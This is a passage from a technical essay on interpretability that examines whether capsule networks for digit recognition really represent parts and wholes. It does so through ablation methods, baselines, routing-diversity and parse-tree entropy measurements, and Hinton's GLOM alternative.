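Suppose the reconstruction error is 0.050 with the template alone, 0.020 with all capsules, 0.030 with ten selected capsules, and 0.045 with ten random capsules. The selected capsules then achieve two thirds of the improvement over the template that all capsules achieve, and the random capsules achieve one sixth. If the conditions above are met, this would show that the selected capsules carry more of the picture's content in a form the decoder can use than the random ones do.

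## Whether a small set of sufficient units is a set of parts

The second premise of the argument is that if ten capsules carry most of a picture's content, they must represent parts. But a small set can also be sufficient for other reasons, for example because each capsule covers most of a digit, or because the experimenter chose capsules that identify the class.

### Five properties of units

Five properties are easy to confuse when describing the capsules that an experimenter keeps:

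- A set of capsules is sufficient if keeping it alone preserves the result. A single capsule that responds to complete 9s could be sufficient for redrawing a 9.
- A set is necessary if removing it destroys the result. If two capsules both detect the stem of a 9, the network can lose either one, so neither is necessary although both represent a part.
- A capsule is local if it responds only to a small area of the image. A capsule that responds to any ink near the top right corner is local, but the ink could be the end of a 5's top line or the corner of a 7.
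- A capsule is class-specific if it is active for only one class. The flat line at the bottom of a 2 is rare in other digits, so a capsule for this line could be class-specific and still represent a part. A capsule for complete 2s would be class-specific too.
- A capsule is part-like if it meets the criterion of part identity, as a loop capsule does when it is active for 6s, 8s and 9s.

The few-capsule test measures only sufficiency. Research on language models has exact measures of both sufficiency and necessity. Researchers there look for circuits, which are small sets of a model's components that account for one behaviour, such as adding two numbers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the sufficiency of a circuit $C$, under the name of faithfulness, as

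$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the average performance, $M$ is the complete model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average value, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything set to its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1. To measure necessity, researchers remove the circuit, keep the rest, and calculate the same ratio, which should now be 0.

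The same ratio works for reconstruction errors. Ten selected capsules that achieve two thirds of the possible improvement over the decoder's template score 0.67. If the template alone has an error of 0.050, and removing the ten from the complete network raises the error only from 0.020 to 0.022, the remaining capsules score 0.93, so they hold nearly everything the selected ten hold. Many different sets would be sufficient in such a network, and there would be no particular reason to call the selected ten its parts.

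Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that even a circuit that is both sufficient and necessary may reveal little about a particular task. They studied five language models and six tasks. When they built circuits from large components, most of the same components recurred across examples of a task. With one of their two selection methods, the median overlap was 88.6%. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but their median overlap between examples was only 3.9%.

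Parts should produce a pattern between these extremes. Removing a loop capsule should harm recognition of 6s, 8s and 9s but not 1s and 7s. To see this pattern, an experimenter has to remove one capsule type at a time and record the damage for every digit.

### How much of a digit one capsule covers

With the filter sizes that Sabour and colleagues chose, each primary capsule takes input from a patch of 17 × 17 pixels, which covers 37% of the image and up to 72% of the 20 × 20 box that holds the digit.

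Each patch is shifted two pixels from the next. In each direction, the first patch covers pixels 1 to 17 and the last covers pixels 11 to 27. If the digit's box is in the middle of the image, it covers pixels 5 to 24, and the patches at four of the 36 grid positions, which hold 128 capsules, lie completely inside it. Even the patch with the least overlap, in the top left corner, covers 42% of the box. All 1,152 capsules also receive input from the same 7 × 7 pixel square in the middle of the image.

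By comparison, the loop of a 9 might fill about 10 × 10 pixels. The eight numbers of a capsule near the middle could therefore encode the loop and most of the stem together.

The patch size is only an upper limit on the area that influences a capsule. The pixel at the centre of a patch affects the capsule through 81 positions in the convolutional layer, whereas a corner pixel affects it through only one. Training could also produce filters that give little weight to most of the patch. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas found that the heatmaps of single primary capsules were concentrated on small areas, and suggest that each capsule models very specific details. This is some evidence that the capsules are local, but the heatmaps show where a small change in a pixel would affect the prediction. Even a detector of complete 9s could have a concentrated heatmap, because it may be most sensitive at the few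 pixels that distinguish a 9 from a 4.

### Two imagined networks

Two hypothetical networks recognise digits equally well. One, the stroke network, has a capsule for each common stroke, and different digits share these capsules. The other, the template network, has several capsules for each digit, and each responds to one common way of writing the whole digit.

Suppose the training images contain two kinds of 9, one with a closed loop and a straight stem, and the other with an open loop and a curled stem. A network whose capsules represent strokes needs two capsules to redraw either kind, one for the loop and one for the stem. A network whose capsules represent whole-digit templates needs only the capsule for that kind of 9. Both networks pass the few-capsule test. A smaller sufficient set is not stronger evidence for parts, because the decoder needs fewer capsules when each one covers more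 of the digit.

The networks respond differently to familiar strokes in a new combination. Suppose two numbers in the output of the "9" capsule describe the digit. The first runs from 0 for a closed loop to 1 for an open one, and the second from 0 for a straight stem to 1 for a curled one. In the stroke network, the loop capsule supplies the first number and the stem capsule supplies the second. In the template network, each capsule votes for both numbers in proportion to how well the image matches its template.

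| Image of a 9 | In training | Stroke network | Template network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, straight stem | yes | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Open loop, curled stem | yes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Open loop, straight stem | no | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Closed loop, curled stem | no | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Each new 9 matches both templates halfway, so the template network gives the same output for two different figures, and no decoder could draw both correctly. If the loop had more weight than the stem in the match, the outputs might be (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4), and a decoder could learn to tell them apart. Even then, opening the loop and curling the stem would move the output along the same line, whereas in the stroke network they move it along two different lines.

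Masking also affects the two networks differently. For a 9 with an open loop and a curled stem, masking the stem capsule in the stroke network removes the information about the curl but not about the opening in the loop. The decoder would still draw a stem, because every 9 it has learned to draw has one. Masking the matching capsule in the template network removes the information about both features.

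A more flexible whole-digit network could pass these tests. A primary capsule outputs eight numbers, so a single capsule for complete 9s could encode the loop and the stem separately. Only a digit that combines parts from different classes would distinguish this network from the stroke network. For example, a continental 7 has a bar like the one in a 4, which would activate the stroke network's bar capsule, but the whole-digit network has no such capsule. The difference might not appear in the reconstruction, because a decoder that was never trained to draw a 7 with a bar would probably omit the bar in both cases. The experimenter would therefore have to examine the primary capsules.

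### The effect of setting capsules to zero

Masking removes information, but it also shortens the class capsule's output. Assume that the votes for the correct class are all equal and point in the same direction, and that their weighted sum has length 3. Squashing turns this into an output of length 0.90. If the experimenter keeps a fraction $q$ of the votes and the couplings stay fixed, the length becomes

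$$\frac{(3q)^2}{1+(3q)^2}$$

| Capsules kept | Share of the votes | Length of the summed input | Length of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 3 | 0.90 |
| 10 of 32 types | 31% | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 128 of 1,152 capsules | 11% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 1,152 capsules | 0.9% | 0.026 | 0.0007 |

The decoder learned to reconstruct digits from outputs with a length of about 0.9. An output of length 0.47 is already unlike those common in training. At a length of 0.0007, the first layer's activations depend almost entirely on its biases, so the decoder would produce almost the same image for every digit. Classification suffers less because it depends only on which class capsule is longest, so ten capsules could preserve the label but not the image.

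If the network repeats the routing after masking, the couplings also change. The class capsules' outputs are shorter, so the routing updates are smaller and the couplings stay closer to the even share of 0.1.

In AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas's experiments, digits remained recognisable with ten capsules, so the votes in their network cannot have been equal. If their units were individual capsules, the ten would have to supply 31% of the summed input, 36 times their equal share, to give an output of length 0.47. This suggests that a few capsules dominate the input to the class capsule. Those capsules could detect complete 9s as easily as parts such as a loop and a stem.

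Matrix capsules avoid some of the shrinkage. In EM routing, the pose of a class capsule is a weighted mean of the votes, and a mean does not shrink just because there are fewer votes. Setting the activations of the masked capsules to zero removes their weight, so if the ten remaining votes agree with the masked ones, the pose barely changes. This may be one reason the matrix capsule network lost so little accuracy on MNIST. Setting only the pose matrices to zero would leave the masked capsules with weight, and their zero votes would pull the mean towards zero.

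### Other ways to remove a capsule

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a unit's output can do damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value acts as false information, for example by making the input resemble a different one. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage on average. They tested this on a small language model that had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% of the damage caused by zero and 33% of that caused by the component's mean output. Most of the apparent importance of these components therefore came from the choice of replacement.

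Zero is a more natural choice in a capsule network than in a language model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats the objection that zero is an arbitrary value in a language model. In the 2017 capsule network, a length of zero means that the entity is absent, and some capsules are close to zero for every image. It is unusual, though, for more than 1,100 capsules to be at zero at once while the image still contains a digit.

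Replacing each masked capsule with its mean output keeps the total input nearer its usual size. But the mean of a loop capsule over all digits describes a partly present loop, which no image contains. If the mean is taken over 9s only, the masked capsules vote for "9" and help reconstruct a typical 9. The reconstruction could then be good whatever the ten remaining capsules contain.

Studies of language models and image classifiers differ on whether zeroing a unit or setting it to its mean does less harm. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that more components of a language model had to be kept with zeroing than with mean replacement. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting a unit in an image classifier to its mean did more harm than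 setting it to zero.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that mean replacement is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activity should lower performance much more often than raise it. The paper also reports that removing the parts it claims are relevant made performance collapse. The argument for mean replacement is weaker for a capsule decoder, because class averages can improve the reconstruction.

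An experimenter can also resample by replacing the masked capsules' outputs with those from another image. Each value is then realistic, but the combination may not be. If the other image is a 6, more than 1,100 capsules' outputs come from the 6 and only ten come from the original 9. If it is another 9, the replacements reveal the class, but the experimenter can still keep the supposed loop capsules from the first 9, take all the others from the second, and check whether the drawing combines the first loop with the second stem. The experimenter would need to average the results over many pairs, which makes resampling slower than zeroing.

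Retraining the decoder on masked outputs adds these short vectors to its training data, but the decoder also learns to fill in whatever the mask removed. Its reconstructions then show what a separate network can extract from the capsules, which may differ from what the capsule network itself uses.

The choice of replacement can also affect conclusions about necessity. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search in a small language model for backup units, which take over when other units fail. Removing one unit at a time identified these backups with a score of 0.60 under zeroing and 0.75 under mean replacement, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that accounts for other removed units scored 0.94 to 0.97 under all four replacements tested. If a capsule network has similar backups, removing its capsules one by one would make important strokes look dispensable.

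### How the selection favours class-specific capsules

AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas ranked primary capsules by their coupling coefficients, and a coupling depends on how a vote compares across classes. Consider two capsules whose votes agree equally well with the "9" capsule, each with an accumulated agreement of 2. One detects complete 9s and has no agreement with the other nine classes. Its coupling to "9" is

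$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 9} = 0.45$$

The other detects loops, and in the early rounds of routing it has also gained an agreement of 1 with both "6" and "8". Its coupling to "9" is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 2e + 7} = 0.37$$

The forward path kept only couplings above 0.4, so it would keep the detector of complete 9s and discard the loop. The backward path has no threshold, but it would also rank the loop lower. The difference disappears if the "6" and "8" capsules are short from the start, because the loop's votes then have little to agree with. But in an ambiguous image, this ranking favours class-specific capsules over capsules for shared strokes, so a selection drawn mostly from one class is weak evidence about the layer as a whole.

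Class-specific units are also not necessarily the most important. Morcos and colleagues measured the rank correlation between units' class selectivity and the damage caused by removing them. It was 0.095 in a small network trained on MNIST and −0.43 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective units from a 50-layer image classifier harmed accuracy less than removing random units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a way to test selectivity without removing units, by adding a term to the training loss that raises or lowers selectivity throughout the network.

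AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas chose $k$, the number of units, by measuring accuracy on validation images, so the selected set was sufficient for classification partly by construction. There are also about $10^{24}$ ways to choose ten capsules from 1,152. Even if only one set in a billion were sufficient, there would be about $10^{15}$ sufficient sets, and finding one would be little evidence of how the network divides a digit.

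### The missing baselines

AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas report no results for random sets of capsules, untrained networks or uniform routing, although each would rule out a different explanation.

Comparing the selected capsules with random sets would show whether the ranking matters. The random sets should match the selected capsules in number, average length and grid position, since capsules near the middle cover more of the digit. Li and Subramani used a similar control, drawing for each circuit a random set of the same size and mix of component types from the rest of the model. They measured necessity as the accuracy after removing the random set minus the accuracy after removing the circuit, divided by the accuracy of the complete model. This corrects for the accuracy lost by removing any components at all. A single random set could be unusually good or bad, so Morcos and colleagues averaged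 over ten random orders of removal.

For the untrained baseline, the experimenter would leave every layer up to and including the primary capsules at random weights and train only the matrices above them and the decoder. Random filters preserve much of an image, and ten primary capsules output 80 numbers, five times as many as the class capsule that the decoder takes as input. If ten random capsules allowed a good reconstruction, learned parts would not be necessary for one.

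Testing a network with uniform routing would show whether the sufficient set depends on assigning parts to wholes. With a single round of routing, every coupling is 0.1, so the experimenter would have to rank capsules another way, such as by how much each one's vote adds to the class capsule's output along the direction of that output. Sabour and colleagues' one-round network classified MNIST almost as well as their three-round network, but it is only a partial baseline because they did not mask its primary capsules. If ten capsules were also sufficient in the one-round network, the sufficiency of ten capsules could not be evidence of a parse tree.

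### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models face a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, much as each primary capsule is supposed to stand for one part.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data made by mixing 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time, into lists of 100 numbers. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders could therefore reconstruct the data well from a few units even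 when most of those units were wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models with some of the weights fixed at random values or held close to them. The versions held close to their random starting values performed almost as well as fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variation, compared with 85%, and scored 0.88, compared with 0.90, on how well a language model could describe what their units respond to. Versions with those weights completely fixed explained only 58% of the variation, so learning did contribute something. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

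Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. In many settings, units from the random models scored about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as units from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in small models. Units from the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular words or word fragments, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. The usual scores did not reflect this difference. A capsule experiment with an untrained network would therefore need to compare what the capsules respond to as well as how well they reconstruct the images.

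Reconstruction from a few units is weaker evidence that those units are meaningful in capsule networks than in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder's decoder only adds up fixed directions, so each unit's contribution can be seen separately, and training rewards using few units. The 2017 capsule decoder mixes its inputs through three layers and adds templates of its own, and the training loss doesn't encourage the network to describe a digit with few primary capsules.

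Another way to check whether units are parts is to train the network several times from different random starts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that many autoencoder units do not recur across such runs, although groups of these units span the same range of directions each time. The units that do recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction. If a capsule network learns strokes because digits consist of strokes, capsules for the common strokes should reappear in most runs. If only the range of directions a group spans recurs, the network has learned a stable description of digits but does not divide them into the same parts each time.

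## Direct measurements of part-whole structure in capsule networks

The third premise is that the network joins parts into wholes. An experimenter can test this without a decoder by recording the coupling coefficients and the lengths of the capsules' outputs for any image.

Mitterreiter and colleagues made the most extensive direct measurements of part-whole structure in capsule networks. They trained 121 architectures, 81 on digits and 40 on CIFAR-10, with between one and eight routing layers. A routing layer is the routing step between one layer of capsules and the next, and the 2017 network has only one.

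Mitterreiter and colleagues' networks differ from the 2017 design. Five convolutional layers produce 16 to 128 primary capsules, each of which takes input from the whole image. Routing runs for ten rounds instead of three, and the initial values of $b_{ij}$ are learned instead of set to zero. For the digit experiments, they trained the networks on MNIST digits placed at random positions in a 40 × 40 frame and stopped at 99.2% accuracy. They then tested the networks on affNIST, where the digits are rotated by up to 20 degrees, sheared by up to 40 degrees, rescaled by up to 20% and shifted by up to eight pixels.

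### Variation in the couplings

Image-specific assignment requires a capsule's couplings to change from image to image. Mitterreiter and colleagues measured this with a score for routing diversity. If a capsule has $n$ possible parents, and $\text{std}(c_i)$ is the standard deviation across images of its coupling to parent $i$, the score is

$$\text{dyr} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{std}(c_i)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}}$$

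The denominator is the standard deviation for a capsule that sends its whole vote to one parent in each image, and to each parent equally often across images, so such a capsule scores 1. Mitterreiter and colleagues multiply the score by $n$ and call the result the expected number of target capsules.

For a capsule with four possible parents, the denominator is 0.433. If the capsule always chooses the same parent, its score is 0. If it alternates evenly between two parents, each of the two couplings has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the score is (0.5 + 0.5)/(4 × 0.433) = 0.58. The expected number of targets is 2.3, although the capsule uses only two. With 16 possible parents, the same alternation would give 4.1. For a capsule that switches cleanly and evenly among $m$ parents, the true number is $m = 1 + (n-1)\,\text{dyr}^2$. The last column of the table uses this formula as a rough correction.

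The figures are averages over ten networks with 16 capsules in each layer except the last. A capsule counts as dead if its length stays close to zero for all images.

| Capsule layer | Capsules alive | Active in an average image | Diversity score | Expected targets | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary) | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.30 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
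| 3 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 (class) | 10.0 | 3.1 | – | – | – |

Capsules in the second and third layers have fewer than two expected targets. The layers above them have 16 capsules each, but only about seven and six, respectively, are alive, and the published figures count only the live ones. A capsule with seven live parents would have 1.7 expected targets if it sent its whole vote to one parent in 90% of images and to another in the rest. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that the routing is almost static and that the couplings don't encode image-specific part-whole relations.

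The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. In a network with four routing layers, the expected numbers of targets were 2.9, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.6. Only 15 of the 32 capsules in the second layer were alive, and only six were alive in each of the next two layers.

A low score can also occur when the learned starting values of $b_{ij}$ strongly favour one parent, because the connection is then nearly fixed before routing begins. This wouldn't happen in a network that starts from zero. A high score doesn't prove that the assignment is correct either, since assigning parents at random would also give a score of 1.

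### Capsules that are always active or always silent

Part identity requires a capsule to be active when its part is present and inactive when it is absent. A capsule for loops, for example, should be inactive for most 1s. In the networks in the table, however, every primary capsule was active for every image, with an average length of 0.95. The same was true of the best network at each depth from one to six routing layers, on both datasets. The lengths of these capsules therefore cannot indicate which parts an image contains. The convolutional layers may be partly responsible, because a capsule that takes input from the whole image always receives some part of the digit. Mitterreiter and colleagues also blame these layers and think capsules need better ones.

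They then tested whether a capsule responds to the same entity from different viewpoints. A change of viewpoint should alter the direction of the capsule's output but not its length. Let $\mathbf{a}$ list a capsule's lengths for a set of images and $\mathbf{a}'$ its lengths for transformed versions of the same images. The agreement between them is

$$\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}'}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{a}'\|}$$

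and equals 1 if the lengths don't change. Agreement fell steadily as Mitterreiter and colleagues rotated, sheared, rescaled or shifted the digits more strongly, in every layer below the class capsules. This measure is lenient towards capsules that are always active. If a capsule's lengths varied at random between 0.9 and 1, the agreement would still be about 0.999.

Agreement also fell in ten networks of the original 2017 design, for which Mitterreiter and colleagues shrank the images to 28 × 28 pixels. That result is harder to interpret because the original design has a separate copy of each capsule type at every grid position, so when a digit moves, one copy should become inactive and another active. A fairer test would compare each type's activity across the whole grid. The newer networks don't have this problem because their primary capsules have no grid positions.

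Dead capsules became more common in deeper networks. In the best digit network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in the fourth layer were dead. Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that a parse tree cannot carry separate information about each class if it has fewer active capsules than there are classes. Yet this network classified 84% of the affNIST digits correctly, although all information about a digit had to pass through the three remaining capsules, which hold 16 numbers each. The numbers inside the capsules must therefore carry most of the information about the digit, whereas in a parse tree much of it should lie in which capsules are active.

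Mitterreiter and colleagues explain the dead capsules with the gradients, which determine how training changes the network. In the notation of the routing equations, these are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{W}_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}}\,\mathbf{u}_i^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{u}_i} = \sum_j \mathbf{W}_{ij}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}}$$

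The first gradient shrinks with the capsule's output $\mathbf{u}_i$, and the second shrinks with the matrices $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$. If both are close to zero, training can hardly increase either. Class capsules avoid this problem because the margin loss acts on them directly. As the correct capsule's length approaches zero, the size of the loss gradient with respect to that length approaches 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The networks were trained with Adam, which enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients, so the argument is strongest for capsules that are almost exactly at zero. It is consistent with the training records, in which no capsule that died became active again.

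The softmax contributes to the problem because it divides each lower capsule's vote among the capsules above, so a higher capsule can end up with almost no input. Self-attention, the corresponding mechanism in transformers, instead normalizes over the inputs to each output, so every output receives a full share of input. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, this avoids the vanishing gradients.

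### Distorted digits and new viewpoints

The spatial relation criterion requires votes to agree when the parts are properly arranged, whatever the viewpoint. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from accuracy on distorted images. Sabour and colleagues supported their design by citing their network's higher accuracy on affNIST, which was 79% compared with 66% for a convolutional network.

Later results suggest that routing was not the cause. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite Gu and Tresp (2020), who found in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* that removing dynamic routing made a capsule network more robust to affine transformations. Mitterreiter and colleagues also retrained 21 of their best digit networks with all couplings fixed at the same value, and all 21 did better on affNIST, by three to eight percentage points. This result is more convincing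 because the networks had been selected for their accuracy with routing.

The simplified network of Gu and colleagues did well on the distorted digits of affNIST without routing. All its primary capsules share one set of matrices, so it has no separate weights for how a loop relates to a 9 and how a stem relates to a 9. A network can therefore cope with distorted digits without storing a separate relation for each part.

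These results don't rule out spatial relations, since votes can depend on them with or without routing. A direct test would move the stem of a 9 and measure whether the votes of the primary capsules still agree, but none of these studies did this.

On CIFAR-10, 19 of the 21 networks that Mitterreiter and colleagues list were more accurate with routing than with uniform couplings, and the other two were equally accurate either way. Mitterreiter and colleagues nevertheless write that uniform couplings gave better accuracy on this dataset too. Without routing, the accuracy of three of the deeper networks fell from between 66% and 76% to between 13% and 21%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. This suggests that these networks failed to train properly, so routing may have helped by making training easier rather than by assigning parts to wholes.

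### Counting parse trees

Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, tried to extract the parse trees themselves. They trained the 2017 network on MNIST without its decoder. For each test image, they took the coupling between each primary capsule and the predicted digit after the last round of routing, and rounded it to one of a few levels. A later version of the study, in Renzulli's *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024), used 11 levels. The 1,152 rounded values together count as the image's parse tree, and two images have the same tree only if all the values match.

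The measure of variety is the entropy of the trees for each predicted digit $j$, averaged over the ten digits:

$$H_j = -\sum_t p(t \mid j)\,\log_2 p(t \mid j)$$

Here $p(t \mid j)$ is the share of images predicted as $j$ that have tree $t$. If 1,000 images of a 9 all have the same tree, the entropy is 0. If half have one tree and half another, the entropy is 1. If every image has a different tree, the entropy is $\log_2 1000 = 9.97$.

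One trained network produced 8,147 distinct trees for the 10,000 test images. Over five training runs, the average entropy was 9.53, close to the maximum.

Renzulli and colleagues pruned the network to reduce the number of distinct trees. They could not minimise the entropy by gradient descent because the rounding step has no useful gradient. During training, a penalty pushed weights with little effect on the loss towards zero. If all the weights in a matrix $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$ are zero, capsule $i$'s vote for $j$ is zero in every image, and its coupling to $j$ varies less. Pruning removed 85.5% of the parameters and lowered the entropy to 4.16, while accuracy stayed at 99.56%. The table gives the median number of distinct trees per digit.

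| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 972 | 489 | 1,007 | 985 | 904 | 856 | 939 | 670 | 968 | 957 |
| After pruning | 40 | 46 | 15 | 39 | 12 | 117 | 182 | 14 | 310 | 9 |

The totals are 8,747 and 784.

### Fewer trees and better trees

The count before pruning exaggerates the disorder. Suppose two images of a 9 are so similar that each of the 1,152 couplings has a 1% chance of rounding to a different level. If these chances are independent, the probability that the two images have the same tree is $0.99^{1152}$, or about one in 100,000. Shifting a 9 by two pixels also produces a new tree, because it activates different copies of the same capsule types, even though the parts and their arrangement stay the same.

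A low count is just as ambiguous. A network with uniform couplings has an entropy of zero because it gives every image the same tree, in which no part is assigned to a particular whole. After one epoch of training, before pruning could have had much effect, the couplings were still almost equal and the entropy was only 1.83, although accuracy was already 97.5%.

Renzulli and colleagues describe the trees of the pruned network as static and consider this an improvement, whereas Mitterreiter and colleagues consider static routing a failure. The two groups measure different kinds of variation. Entropy covers only variation among images with the same predicted digit, while routing diversity pools all digits. In a good parse, the upper loop of an 8 and the loop of a 9 would have different parents, but two similar 9s would have nearly the same tree. Neither measure shows whether the couplings change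 because the parts belong to a different whole.

Renzulli and colleagues overlaid the images that shared a tree. For the digit 0, these groups of images differed in rotation and position. For 7 and 9, the overlays showed strokes that the images had in common. They interpret these strokes as shared parts, but a network with one tree for each common way of writing the whole digit could produce the same overlays.

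If the trees left after pruning described parts and wholes more accurately, accuracy on unfamiliar views should rise as the number of trees falls. Pruning improved accuracy on affNIST, but the size of the gain did not correspond well to the fall in entropy. In networks that stopped training at 99.22% accuracy on undistorted digits, pruning raised affNIST accuracy from 77.9% to 81.8%, while entropy hardly changed, from 8.64 to 8.45. In fully trained networks, accuracy rose by only two points, from 83.1% to 85.2%, although entropy fell to 5.93. On smallNORB photographs taken from new elevations, Renzulli found that pruning halved the entropy, from 5.01 to 2.47, while accuracy went from 77.4% to 77.0%.

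Pruning may also favour the wrong features. In *Capsule networks do not need to model everything*, Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2025) aim to make the network focus only on the object of interest. Heatmaps in Renzulli's thesis show that a pruned network trained on photographs of cats and dogs focused on features specific to one animal or the other, and less on people and cages. Ignoring the cages is useful, but a network with part-whole structure should also represent parts that cats and dogs share, such as eyes, even though these help little in telling the animals apart.

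### Shallow networks and other routing methods

Capsule networks have no agreed definition, so one could argue that these failures are specific to particular implementations. Mitterreiter and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one routing procedure, though they expect other softmax-based procedures to have similar problems. They did not test EM routing, which had worked well on smallNORB.

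Another reply is that shallow networks may still assign parts in their only routing layer. The digit experiments partly support this. The best network with one routing layer had no dead capsules and a diversity score of 0.31, equivalent to a clean choice between about two digits. But on CIFAR-10, the best such network scored 0.06, so its couplings hardly varied. The digit score also has a simpler explanation. When an image contains a single digit, every capsule can couple to the predicted class, whether it represents a part, a whole digit or nothing recognisable. The couplings then vary because the prediction varies. Images with two digits would be a better test, because capsules for different strokes should couple to different classes in the same image.

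Other routing methods behave differently. Renzulli measured entropy on MNIST for four designs and tested them on smallNORB. The smallNORB figures are for unpruned networks. Routing in γ-CapsNet pushes each capsule towards a single parent, while Efficient-CapsNet uses a form of self-attention without repeated rounds.

| Network | Entropy on MNIST | Entropy after pruning | Accuracy, familiar elevations | Accuracy, new elevations |
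|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 design | 9.53 | 4.16 | 90.5% | 77.4% |
| γ-CapsNet | 1.87 | 1.34 | 89.6% | 75.5% |
| DeepCaps | 5.26 | 3.10 | 95.0% | 83.2% |
| Efficient-CapsNet | 4.38 | 2.60 | 97.8% | 85.0% |

The γ-CapsNet produces far fewer trees than the 2017 design but does slightly worse on new viewpoints. Efficient-CapsNet does best, but Renzulli found that its couplings collapse to similar values and its routing builds no proper parse tree, except on simple datasets such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. These networks differ in more than their routing, so the table cannot isolate the effect of routing, but it contains no evidence that tidier trees improve recognition from new viewpoints. Renzulli concedes that capsule networks cannot yet produce an ideal parse tree from complex images.

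In recent work, Levi and van der Wilk designed a synthetic dataset to test directly whether a network has inferred the parts of objects, which is hard to check when the network is trained only to classify whole objects. They used it to locate the bottleneck in a prominent capsule model, and found that self-attention over an unordered set of parts is highly effective at inferring wholes. This weakens the case for routing by agreement, because a more widely used mechanism can do what Sabour and colleagues designed routing to do.

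Reuse is still the least tested of the four criteria. AffNIST and smallNORB show familiar kinds of objects from new angles, but neither combines known parts into a new kind of whole.

### Hinton's alternative

Some of Hinton's reasons for giving up dedicated capsules in 2021 anticipate these findings. Besides the difficulty of deciding what counts as one type of part, he pointed out that capsule models had succeeded only on small datasets, and with considerable effort. He also objected that EM routing can change the weight of a vote but not the vote itself. A round eye has no particular orientation, so it cannot determine the tilt of the face. Similarly, a nearly circular loop in a 9 reveals little about the digit's slant, but its capsule must still cast a definite vote.

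Sabour adds in her thesis that earlier capsule networks assume at most one instance of each type of part in a capsule's input area. An 8 can easily violate this assumption, since both its loops may lie within one 17 × 17 patch.

Hinton's proposed alternative, GLOM, gives every location in the image a stack of about five vectors, one for each level of the part-whole hierarchy. It has no capsules for particular parts and no routing. In an image of a 9, all locations on the loop should settle on one vector at the level of parts, and those on the stem should settle on another. At the level of the whole, every location on the digit should have the same vector. Hinton calls a group of locations with matching vectors an island. The islands form the parse tree because each one lies within a larger island at the next level.

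The vectors reach this state through repeated updates. Each new vector is a weighted average of four things: a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, the vector's previous value, and the vectors at the same level in nearby locations. Similar neighbours count for more. The weight that location $x$ gives to location $y$ is

$$w_{xy} = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbf{L}_x\cdot\mathbf{L}_y)}{\sum_z \exp(\beta\,\mathbf{L}_x\cdot\mathbf{L}_z)}$$

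where $\mathbf{L}_x$ is the vector at location $x$ and a larger $\beta$ concentrates the weight on the most similar neighbours. Locations on the loop can start with a vague prediction about the digit's slant and refine it as information arrives from the stem. The loops of a 6 and a 9 can also have similar vectors without having to share a capsule, which should make reuse easier.

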